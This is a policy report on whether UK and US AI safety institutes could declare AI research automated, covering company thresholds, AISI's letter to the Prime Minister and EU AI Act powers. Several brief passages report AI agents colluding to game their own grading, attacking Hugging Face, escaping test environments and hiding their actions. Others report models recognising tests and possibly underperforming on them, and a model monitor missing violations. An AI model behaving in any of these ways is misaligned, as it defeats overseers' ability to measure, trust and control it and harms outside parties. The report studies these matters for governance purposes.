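# Could government AI safety institutes declare that AI research has been automated?

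## The institutes, the thresholds and what a declaration could mean

AI research automation means handing over AI research and development, in part or in full, to AI systems. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, moved a good deal of this work to their own models during 2026. Some have also promised extra precautions once automation passes a stated level. A level that is set in advance and should trigger some action when crossed is called a research automation threshold. At present, each company judges for itself whether it has crossed its own threshold.

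The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that already test frontier models, so they are the obvious candidates to take over judging whether AI research has crossed a threshold. They would do this by issuing a declaration, an official public statement that it has or has not. People disagree about whether the institutes could do it, partly because people use "certify" for quite different acts.

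### A research team's week

In November 2026, five researchers at OpenAI might choose a question, such as whether a change in training makes a model better at long tasks. AI agents, programs that carry out many-step work on their own, would write the code, run the experiments, fix the tooling when it breaks and write up the results. The researchers would read the results, drop the ideas that look weak and have the agents continue with the rest.

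According to OpenAI figures reported in ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post on a letter that AISI sent to the British Prime Minister that month, each OpenAI researcher directs on average nearly six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. At that rate, a team of five directs almost 150 days of agent work in a five-day week, alongside its own 25 days of work, compared with about twelve in January. Without human help, the agents finish nearly half of the research tasks that take several hours. But an hour of an agent's time may be worth more or less than an hour of a researcher's, so the amount of delegated work alone doesn't show whether the team gets to a better model any sooner.

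AISI's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 describes the same division of labour across the industry. Agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026), an OpenAI employee gives a similar account, saying that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models and that AI systems run the experiments humans direct.

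Recursive self-improvement is the end point of automation, at which AI systems build better successors with little or no human work. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes it as a chain in which each AI system designs and creates a better one. This is clearly different from a chatbot that helps with code, but the cases in between are harder to classify. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, counts any use of AI that speeds up progress in AI research as automation, and by that definition automation began some time ago. A government that wants to declare that AI research has been automated therefore has to specify how much automation it means.

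### Why a government would want to know

AISI's first reason is that faster progress would bring forward capabilities with both good and bad uses, such as those useful for offensive hacking or biological misuse, and could outpace the work of measuring capabilities, assessing risks and testing safeguards. Its second is that the more of the research AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next, even if progress does not speed up. A threshold that detects a sudden speed-up may therefore miss a gradual withdrawal of people from the research.

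It is unclear how large the speed-up could be. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) takes seriously the possibility of a very large one. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, but companies can run many copies of an AI system at once, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* argues that automation could compress years of progress into months or less, and that heads of government urgently need to prepare. AISI is more guarded and notes reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

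The experts whom CSET gathered in July 2025 did not agree either. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026, records no consensus on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or level off, but it does call automated research a potential source of "major strategic surprise". It also finds that more data might not settle the disagreement, which makes a threshold harder to certify. The experts held different assumptions about how AI research works, so each side could read the same new figures as support. They still wanted better figures, since the evidence came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. In 2026, after the workshop, Anthropic's reported share of research work that AI does under only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months, but companies still choose which figures to release.

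Policy has started to depend on the answer. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Pacing that research would require some way to tell how fast it is moving.

### The two institutes

AISI is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team set up in 2023. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its first jobs were to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Ministers wrote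 that evaluations might track the use of AI systems to create more powerful ones. They also wrote that the institute would not be a regulator, label any system "safe" or be responsible for decisions to release a model. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute to signal a closer focus on crime and national security.

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023 and placed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This report uses the older and more common abbreviation, CAISI, for the body under both names.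 CAISI evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities and has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The same article, citing the website The Information, reported a plan to move three of CAISI's senior officials into the White House.

### Where the companies have drawn their lines

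Most of the existing thresholds were set by the companies themselves. Anthropic's are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's in its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's in its Frontier Safety Framework. Broadly, under all three, the company tests and rates its own model, and a high rating obliges it to do more. In *Path to Astra*, for example, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and that this called for stronger safeguards.

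The research automation thresholds below are those Anthropic applied in November 2026, those in the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework, and those in the September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's.

| Company and level | Where the line falls | What the company has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as if every researcher had a very able mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Help to human staff |
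| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI research runs without people: either an agent outdoes human research scientists, or a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | What a model can do alone, or the pace of progress |
| Anthropic, by substitution | A model could stand in for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | What a model can do alone |
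| Anthropic, by pace | AI capabilities advance in one year as far as they would in two at the baseline rate, with automation as a substantial cause | The pace of progress |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | The pace of progress |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at about the same cost | What a model can do alone |

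OpenAI's row may become outdated. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was redrafting the whole framework. OpenAI has since rated its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "High" for self-improvement.

None of the six lines refers to the share of research work that a company has delegated to AI, though companies have begun to publish that share. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers the public three measures: how much of AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. OpenAI's agent-days are a similar figure. They describe how much work is delegated, which can differ from both what the AI is able to do and how fast research moves. The team of five could delegate 150 days of work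 a week and get to the next model no sooner, if its experiments are all waiting for chips. A company could double its pace by buying twice the hardware, without delegating any work. Or a model might be able to replace the whole team while the company, out of caution, keeps the team in place.

Anthropic has had the most practice at wording such a threshold, and its revisions show the difficulties. In March 2025 Anthropic (2023), in the public log of changes to its policy, split the threshold in two: the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling, roughly the growth in the computing power and algorithms behind its models. By February 2026 it was getting hard to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold of this kind. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but admitted that ruling it out with confidence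 now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". In April 2026 it clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" meant progress in AI capabilities overall, not the productivity of researchers. The two are very different, since a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for a training run.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the parts of the current pace test. Anthropic compares its pace both with what it would expect if AI made no significant contribution and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and a continued trend must look likely to bring still greater acceleration. The company may either "observe or expect" the doubling. An outside examiner applying this test would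 have to estimate how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, and might also have to judge a forecast.

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had seen in current models. A day earlier it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because one is about a model and the other is about the company's trajectory. But a government body trying to establish whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold would have got a different answer depending on which statement it read. In the same series of filings, Anthropic acknowledged that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration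 until after it happened.

Estimates can fall very close to a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they had not.

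In December 2026 Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, began a series on identifying recursive self-improvement. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* considers how to tell it from routine AI development and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because the same model can be used in a lab where people approve every experiment or in one where nobody does, and a regulator might care far more about the second. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* combines the aim of building an automated AI researcher with a call for shared measurements across countries.

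### What it would mean to certify

An institute that had chosen its threshold and gathered its evidence could do any of three things, all of which people call certifying.

An institute could publish a measurement, with a range and an account of its method. It might report that agents lead a certain share of the work at the companies studied, or that progress is running at 1.6 to 2.1 times the old rate. AISI already publishes measurements of other capabilities. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of testing and found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. The figure becomes a declaration once the institute compares it with a threshold and announces whether it falls above or below. The institute stakes its reputation on the result, but no one is obliged to act on it.

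An institute could warn ministers. A warning can rest on confidential evidence, a forecast, or the considered concern of people who have seen many models, and it can include a probability. A private warning would not be a declaration, though AISI's November letter to the Prime Minister was published on the government's website. Under AISI's 2023 founding document, the institute's evaluations serve as an "early warning system" for the most concerning risks, which leaves room for such warnings.

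Or it could issue a binding finding, a declaration that changes what someone is legally required or allowed to do. For example, such a finding could require a company to admit inspectors or bar it from starting a training run. This would need a statute, and AISI's founders did not set it up as a regulator. The finding would also have to be a yes or a no. The company could challenge it in court, so the institute would need a test that a judge can follow and evidence it is free to disclose.

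METR's figure of 1.97 illustrates how much the choice matters. It is useful as a published measurement. A judgment of "plausible" is more than enough to justify a warning, and a minister who heard it only after the fact would be right to complain. But 1.97 would not support a binding finding if the threshold were two, and the company's lawyers would add that most of the researchers who looked at the evidence leaned the other way.

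There are four views on what role the institutes should play. The first is that AISI and CAISI can make the declaration now, because they already test the models and a declaration requires only a published judgement. The second is that only a body with legal powers to demand evidence and attach consequences can certify anything, much as the European Commission does when it designates an AI model for extra duties. The third, more cautious view is that the institutes should tell ministers what they see and leave the announcement and the decision to people who answer to voters. The fourth is that someone other than a government institute should make the declaration.

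## The view that the institutes can already declare it

On this view, AISI or CAISI needs no new law to declare that AI research has been automated, and can leave ministers, companies and other governments to decide how to respond. People would only need to believe the declaration, and most arguments for the view are reasons why they would.

### Why people might believe an institute

Every frontier developer has a commercial stake in its own assessments. Announcing that a model has crossed a threshold can commit the company to expensive safeguards, but it also advertises the model. A public institute such as AISI has no models to sell. It sits inside a government department, so a minister answers for it in Parliament and MPs can question its directors. It could also apply one definition to every company, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each apply their own.

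AISI also tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta before wider release, according to the newspaper Eastern Eye. A company that finds its newest model improving unusually fast can't easily tell whether its rivals' unreleased models are doing the same, but an institute that tests all of them can. Eastern Eye also reports that AISI's recent tests caught systems attempting cyberattacks, inventing fake identities and hiding what they had done, without being told to. Because AISI's staff are civil servants, they can hold security clearances, so intelligence agencies can tell them things that a nonprofit evaluator may never hear, for instance about laboratories abroad.

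The AI Security Institute also has a reputation to draw on. It calls itself the world's largest government team doing AI safety and security research. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), Cavanaugh and Camilleri think its way of working is under threat, but they credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and recruiting strong technical people into government for less than the private sector pays. They count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

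An institute's findings can also have effects without the institute enforcing anything. The UK leaves AI to its existing regulators, and in January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords, in an exchange on Westminster Brief, that AISI's findings would inform them. AISI could establish the facts and leave those regulators to act on them. This works better for a medical chatbot than for AI research, though, because no existing UK regulator is responsible for overseeing how a company builds its next model.

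The accountability is real, but it can be slow. In September 2026 a Commons committee complained, in a letter copied to a minister and published on the UK Parliament website, that it had waited almost two months for AISI to answer a request for a meeting. AISI had then offered a date in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away.

AISI's access to the models is also incomplete. On 9 September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model for testing. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. AISI had nevertheless tested OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November, as shown by the results in its directors' letter to the Prime Minister.

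### The letter of 29 November

The *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is the nearest thing to a declaration so far. AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote the four-page letter, which is dated 29 November. No 10 and AISI both published it the next day.

By then Burnham had already read from it in Parliament. He was appearing before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the Commons select committees question the Prime Minister. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked about AI systems that advance faster than anyone's ability to keep them safe, and Burnham answered by quoting two passages (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

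In the opening passage, the directors wrote that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". They called it "highly uncertain" how far this will go and whether AI could ever build more capable AI with no people involved. Burnham then read their conclusion, in which they "remain highly uncertain" but believe that, if nothing changes, AI capabilities "could advance faster" than people's ability to supervise and control AI systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a blunter sentence from AISI about safety techniques, which says there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

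Between the two passages, Burnham told the MPs in his own words that it would appear the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed those words to AISI's letter, so within hours newspaper readers had read a firmer statement credited to AISI than the one Burnham had quoted from it. This is a practical problem for the view that publication is enough. If an institute publishes a hedged paragraph and no verdict, a politician or reporter will supply one, and readers will credit it to the institute.

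### Where the figures came from

Most people learned of the evidence behind the letter's conclusions through press and blog accounts, of which ai-monitor's was the most detailed. In the table below, the row on cyber tasks comes from Woollacott (2026), *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, and the other rows come from ai-monitor.

| Item of evidence | Who produced it | What it describes |
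|---|---|---|
| Each researcher directs nearly six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, against half a day at the start of the year | OpenAI | Work delegated to AI |
| Agents finish almost half of these research tasks, which take several hours, without human help | OpenAI | What agents can do alone |
| AI leads 26% of research and development, against under 1% in February | Anthropic | Work delegated to AI |
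| Models are improving about twice as fast as before | METR, from internal company data | Pace of progress |
| GPT-6.2 Astra rates "High" for AI self-improvement | OpenAI | The company's own threshold |
| About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, and people read about 50 of some 100,000 transcripts that automated monitoring flags | Apparently Anthropic | Human oversight |
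| About 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together for five days in July to manipulate their own grading, and about 700 of them then attacked the Hugging Face platform | Unclear | Loss of control inside a company |
| As a monitor of another model, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of known violations, and 51% when it could read that model's written reasoning | Unclear | Reliability of AI oversight |
| GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was in a test in 85% of test runs | AISI | Reliability of testing |
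| The length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February in under five | AISI | Hacking ability |

Every figure that directly describes the automation of AI research came from a company, or from METR working with a company's internal data. The two measurements that clearly belong to AISI are about other things. In the cyber trend, the length of task that a model can manage grows nearly threefold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and more than fivefold if it doubles every five. Woollacott adds that the strongest models since February have improved faster still. The trend is consistent with AI speeding up its own development, but it can't show how much of the speed-up AI caused, because a model can also get better at hacking when its developer buys more chips or collects better training data.

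The 85% figure matters mostly for how far tests can be trusted. A safety test is informative only if a model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use. AISI's staff had tried to disguise their tests, but the model still recognised most of them, so its good behaviour in those runs is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. This supports the directors' sentence about safety techniques quite directly. It also makes AISI's own position harder, because models that can recognise a test of their research skills could underperform on it. An institute relying on such tests might then announce that a threshold was still some way off when it wasn't.

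The company figures are hard to combine because they measure different things. OpenAI counts agents' hours, and its agents do nearly six days of work for each day a researcher works, or roughly 85% of the total working time. Anthropic counts the share of work that AI leads while people supervise, which is 26%. These figures can't show which company has automated more, and the letter, as reported, puts them side by side without converting them. A public body could fix this by using a common definition, which is one of the better arguments for having an institute do the job.

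The companies also may not know their own operations well. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. A company that missed 700 of its agents attacking another firm may miscount what its agents do.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Three days before the Liaison Committee met, Byrne wrote to Anthropic asking why METR's published report on the company had so many redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but would not give the committee the unredacted report because the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

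AISI's endorsement would therefore be very valuable if its staff had compared the companies' figures with the companies' own records. ai-monitor describes the letter as resting on AISI's own safety tests and on internal data from the laboratories, but mentions no such comparison, and Burnham didn't mention one to the committee. Without one, AISI's signature shows that experienced people find the figures credible. That is useful, but a reader who distrusts OpenAI's numbers has no new reason to accept them.

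### A trend without a threshold

To count as a declaration, the letter would have needed to include a threshold and a judgment on whether anyone had crossed it. Neither appears in the passages that Burnham read out, or in the accounts by ai-monitor, Woollacott and Reuters. The directors described a trend and forecast what "could" happen, and they said both were highly uncertain. The only threshold crossing in the evidence comes from OpenAI, which rated its own model against its own framework.

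De Zoete and Burnikell could have written a declaration from the same evidence, and it would have come out differently depending on the threshold:

- They could have borrowed Anthropic's test of pace. With METR's estimate of about double and Anthropic's broad agreement, they could have announced that one company was at the threshold or very near it.
- They could have drawn the line where AI leads more than half of a company's research. Anthropic, at 26%, would have been well short of it.
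- They could have drawn it where agents do more than half of the working hours. OpenAI would then have crossed it some time ago.

No statute stops AISI from picking any of these thresholds. But the answer depends so heavily on the choice that an institute would have to defend its threshold at least as carefully as its data, and preferably set it before seeing the figures. Otherwise, a company on the wrong side could fairly complain that AISI had chosen the threshold to single it out.

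The directors may also be holding back because they think they lack evidence. One stated subject of AISI's primer, released the day No 10 published the letter, is the evidence that would help governments and the public keep track. An institute that already had enough evidence for a verdict would have less reason to list what it needs.

Someone who holds the view could reply that none of this affects the legal point. The directors put an alarming judgement in writing, the Prime Minister's office published it, and nobody had to amend a law. A firmer statement would have faced no more legal obstacles than the hedged one. I think this is right about the law, so the difficulty lies in the evidence. AISI was free to make a declaration on 29 November, but for its most important figures it would have been vouching for other people's measurements.

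### What the government did

The Prime Minister's Office responded on the same afternoon that it published the letter, announcing a new Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham gave the Liaison Committee four principles for an international agreement. People should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents rapidly. Independent experts, possibly embedded inside the laboratories, should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Governments should aim for the greatest benefit while keeping the technology away from bad actors. Burnham's *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026) followed that evening.

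He wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt these ideas as a "Manchester Compact". He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and gave AISI the job of publishing details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

The letter probably didn't cause all of this. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, on 28 November, the day before the letter's date. Byrne's committee had published a report two weeks earlier that, by Byrne's account, contained many of the same principles. Burnham told the MPs that his statement came from conversations with the laboratories and other leaders as well as from AISI. The Budget had already assigned £500 million to a package that includes testing frontier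 AI and strengthening cyber defences. Other measures in the announcement, such as a review of every department's cyber security, responded to an attack the previous week on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham believed AI had assisted.

So the four-page letter still had a considerable effect, because it gave an official basis to a change of policy that was already under way. It is less clear that AISI can take the credit for publishing it. AISI doesn't always need a request from No 10 to publish, and it releases other work under its own name, including the Frontier AI Trends Report. But the directors addressed this letter to the Prime Minister, Burnham, and according to his office he asked AISI to release it. A Prime Minister who disliked the message, or had political reasons to withhold it, might not have asked.

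The package put no new duty on frontier developers. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI. When Byrne asked whether the laboratories would follow the principles, Burnham replied that some people in the laboratories had become worried and thought intervention was needed. Four days later, White refused to hand over the unredacted report, in a letter that also praised Anthropic's partnership with AISI.

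### What the critics said

Most of the criticism was about what the government could do with the warning, not whether AISI had got its facts right. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) noted that Burnham was aiming for safeguards by the G20 summit in November 2027, and suggested that, judging by his first four months in office, the timetable "could shift dramatically". Burnham had conceded to the MPs that the world couldn't wait that long. Barker contrasted the Prime Minister's global ambitions with his AI minister Kanishka Narayan's advice to the public that week to open a second bank account in case of cyberattacks.

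ai-monitor found the letter sober and took its evidence seriously. Its complaint was that regulation in Europe and elsewhere starts when a company releases a product, while the most capable models now spend months inside the laboratories helping to build their successors before any public tester sees them. This is a serious problem for the view that publication suffices, because those are exactly the months in which AI research would become automated. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing twelve days before the letter, had already identified the weakness: AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. An institute can publish whatever it knows, but what it knows about internal use depends on what companies choose to show it.

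The reception does support one part of the case, which is that people believed AISI. Reuters, a sceptical magazine writer and a blogger who distrusts AI companies all treated its judgement as authoritative, and the Prime Minister based a statement to Parliament on it within a day. People would take a declaration from an institute with that standing seriously, provided it had a threshold for making one. The obvious place to set a threshold is in the standards AISI has to publish before the Miami meeting. Under its current powers, AISI could define a level of AI research automation, invite companies and other governments to dispute the definition, and then compare the next round of company figures with it.

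## The view that only a body with legal powers can certify, and the EU precedent

AISI can now set a threshold and compare company figures with it, but the companies would still choose which figures to hand over. People who think certification requires legal powers believe this would undermine any certification by AISI. An EU law already gives officials such powers over large AI models, and parts of it might suit AI research automation.

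### The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, argued for legal powers in the UK in a report of 13 July 2026. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the institute credited AISI with world-class technical capacity but found that it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action. AISI can therefore identify a risk that nobody has the power to prevent. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated AI regulator that could compel developers to give access to their models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it finds harm.

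The Ada Lovelace Institute made this argument before the report came out. In August 2025, when the government was expected to consult on an AI bill, it proposed five tests for the bill. MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) reports that they included who decides what "safe AI" means, how the government could know that a system is safe to deploy, and what powers to intervene regulators would have. Ada Lovelace wanted AI regulated in line with industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals. A medicines regulator doesn't need a drug company's goodwill to see its trial results, because the company can't sell the drug without approval.

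The Ada Lovelace Institute doesn't think better testing would be enough. For an earlier study, it reviewed the research literature and interviewed developers, outside evaluators, academics and campaigners. It concluded that evaluations are useful but can't establish by themselves that a product is safe (ITPro, *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*). The AI Security Institute likewise says its own tests are not "government safety certificates".

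These proposals are about the safety of models in general and would need some changes to cover research automation. A regulator with the power to test models could learn what a model can do, but not how much of a company's research the model is doing or whether progress has sped up. For that, the regulator would need staff records, computing budgets and logs of what agents did. Conditions on public release would come too late. A regulator that may intervene only after finding harm would have to explain what harm a faster research programme had done.

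The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Liam Byrne chairs, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published eleven days before AISI's letter to the Prime Minister. At least five would hinder a binding finding on research automation. The UK has no agreed risk thresholds, no legal right of access to models, no independent check on companies' safety claims, too few controls on training and internal use, and no power to stop a deployment. The committee also points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when a public body's assessment differs from the company's. METR and Anthropic came close to that situation over the August risk report.

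Supporters of legal powers disagree about who should hold them. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn AISI into an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that also favours a narrow law on frontier AI, opposes this, warning in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that regulating would threaten AISI's status as a trusted technical body. The Ada Lovelace Institute's plan for a dedicated regulator could avoid this problem, with AISI supplying the technical judgement and the regulator issuing the finding. The government has tabled a clause on inspecting and testing AI companies (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*), but it is part of a bill on cyber security.

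The record of voluntary testing supports both sides. According to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release. No statute required it to. But when the White House asked companies in September 2026 to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, AISI had no legal power to insist on access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is short for most purposes, but a body watching for a sudden change could miss part of it in that time.

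### How a model enters the EU's strictest class

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on providers of what it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots, can competently do a wide range of tasks. A systemic risk is, roughly, one that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could do damage across the EU.

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two ways for a model to enter the class. The model can have "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Or the Commission, the EU's executive, can designate the model by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

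Capabilities are hard to define in law, so the Act adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, to train it. The Commission can change this figure and add benchmarks through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block.

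The European Commission's *Article 52* page explains that the developer itself must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) adds that the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. The developer has to show that the model doesn't present a systemic risk despite the computing power that went into it, and can't just argue that the threshold is arbitrary. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

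If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model once it learns of it. It can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). The Commission must consider the criteria in the Act's *Annex XIII* (SpringLex, 2024), which cover the model's size, its training data, the computing power used to train it, the kinds of input and output it handles, its results on capability tests, its reach in the European market and its number of users. A developer with new reasons can ask for a reassessment six months after such a designation.

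The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for the class or poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires a simple majority of members to back the alert, which means 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The alert goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to SpringLex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025), the office has two weeks to process a complete alert, after which it either starts to use its powers or closes the matter.

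Once a model is in the class, its developer must evaluate it, including by having people try to break its safeguards. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

### A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations

Suppose a developer approves a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations on 15 February 2027. The run will use 10,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so it will take about 35 days. If it starts on 1 March, it will pass 10²⁵ operations on 12 March and finish on 4 April.

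The developer can work all this out on 15 February, so it knows then that it will cross the threshold and has until 1 March to notify the Commission. That deadline may fall before any of the chips have started. The notification must include the information needed to show that the condition is met, in this case the planned number of operations and how the developer calculated it.

The developer might also argue for an exception on the grounds that it is spending much of the computing power on an unproven method and expects the model to lag well behind the best ones. In February the model doesn't exist yet, so the developer can support this only with forecasts from smaller runs. The Commission might well find that evidence too weak. The model would then stay in the class, and the developer would have to meet all the extra duties, though it could challenge the decision in the EU's courts. If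 the Commission accepted the argument, the model would leave the class despite using three times the threshold amount of computing power.

In this example, the developer counts the operations, applies the threshold and reports the result. If the developer doesn't object, the Commission has nothing to decide. The EU precedent is therefore better evidence that a law can make companies report a number than that an official body can make a contested finding.

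Suppose instead that the developer had found a more efficient method and matched the capabilities of the strongest models using only 8 × 10²⁴ operations. The presumption wouldn't apply, though the model would still belong in the class. If the developer objected, the Commission would have to make a case about the model's capabilities, perhaps after an alert from the panel. This is much closer to what an institute would have to do to declare that a company had automated its research.

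### The powers since August 2026

The rules on the class and the duties that come with it have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could not enforce them. According to its explainer, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Act sets out these powers:

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it allows |
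|---|---|---|
| Demand information (Article 91) | To check that a developer is complying | Orders for documents and explanations |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | When the documents aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a panel alert | Tests of the model itself, with access to source code if needed and help from outside experts |
| Order measures (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate; an order to reduce risk needs serious, substantiated concern from an evaluation | Orders to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
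| Fine a developer (Article 101) | For deliberate or negligent breaches, including false answers and refused access | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. As of 27 July 2026, the Commission's online text, which marks the amendments, shows no changes to Article 51, so the compute presumption and both routes into the class remain.

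The AI Office first used these powers in response to incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments. The scientific panel, which the Commission appointed in June 2026, held a special meeting about the incidents on 9 October and has since contributed questions to the office's formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked about every instance in which a model breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result.

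The Commission could demand the unredacted METR report that Anthropic withheld from Byrne's committee if it needed the report to check compliance. Commercial sensitivity would be a poor excuse for refusing, because the Act obliges officials to keep trade secrets confidential. For the same reason, the public probably wouldn't see the redacted parts and would still have to trust the Commission's assessment of them.

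The Commission doesn't appear to have designated any model against its developer's wishes. Its November account of the enforcement work mentions requests for information but no designations. Nobody knows yet how much evidence the Commission would need to successfully defend a contested designation in court.

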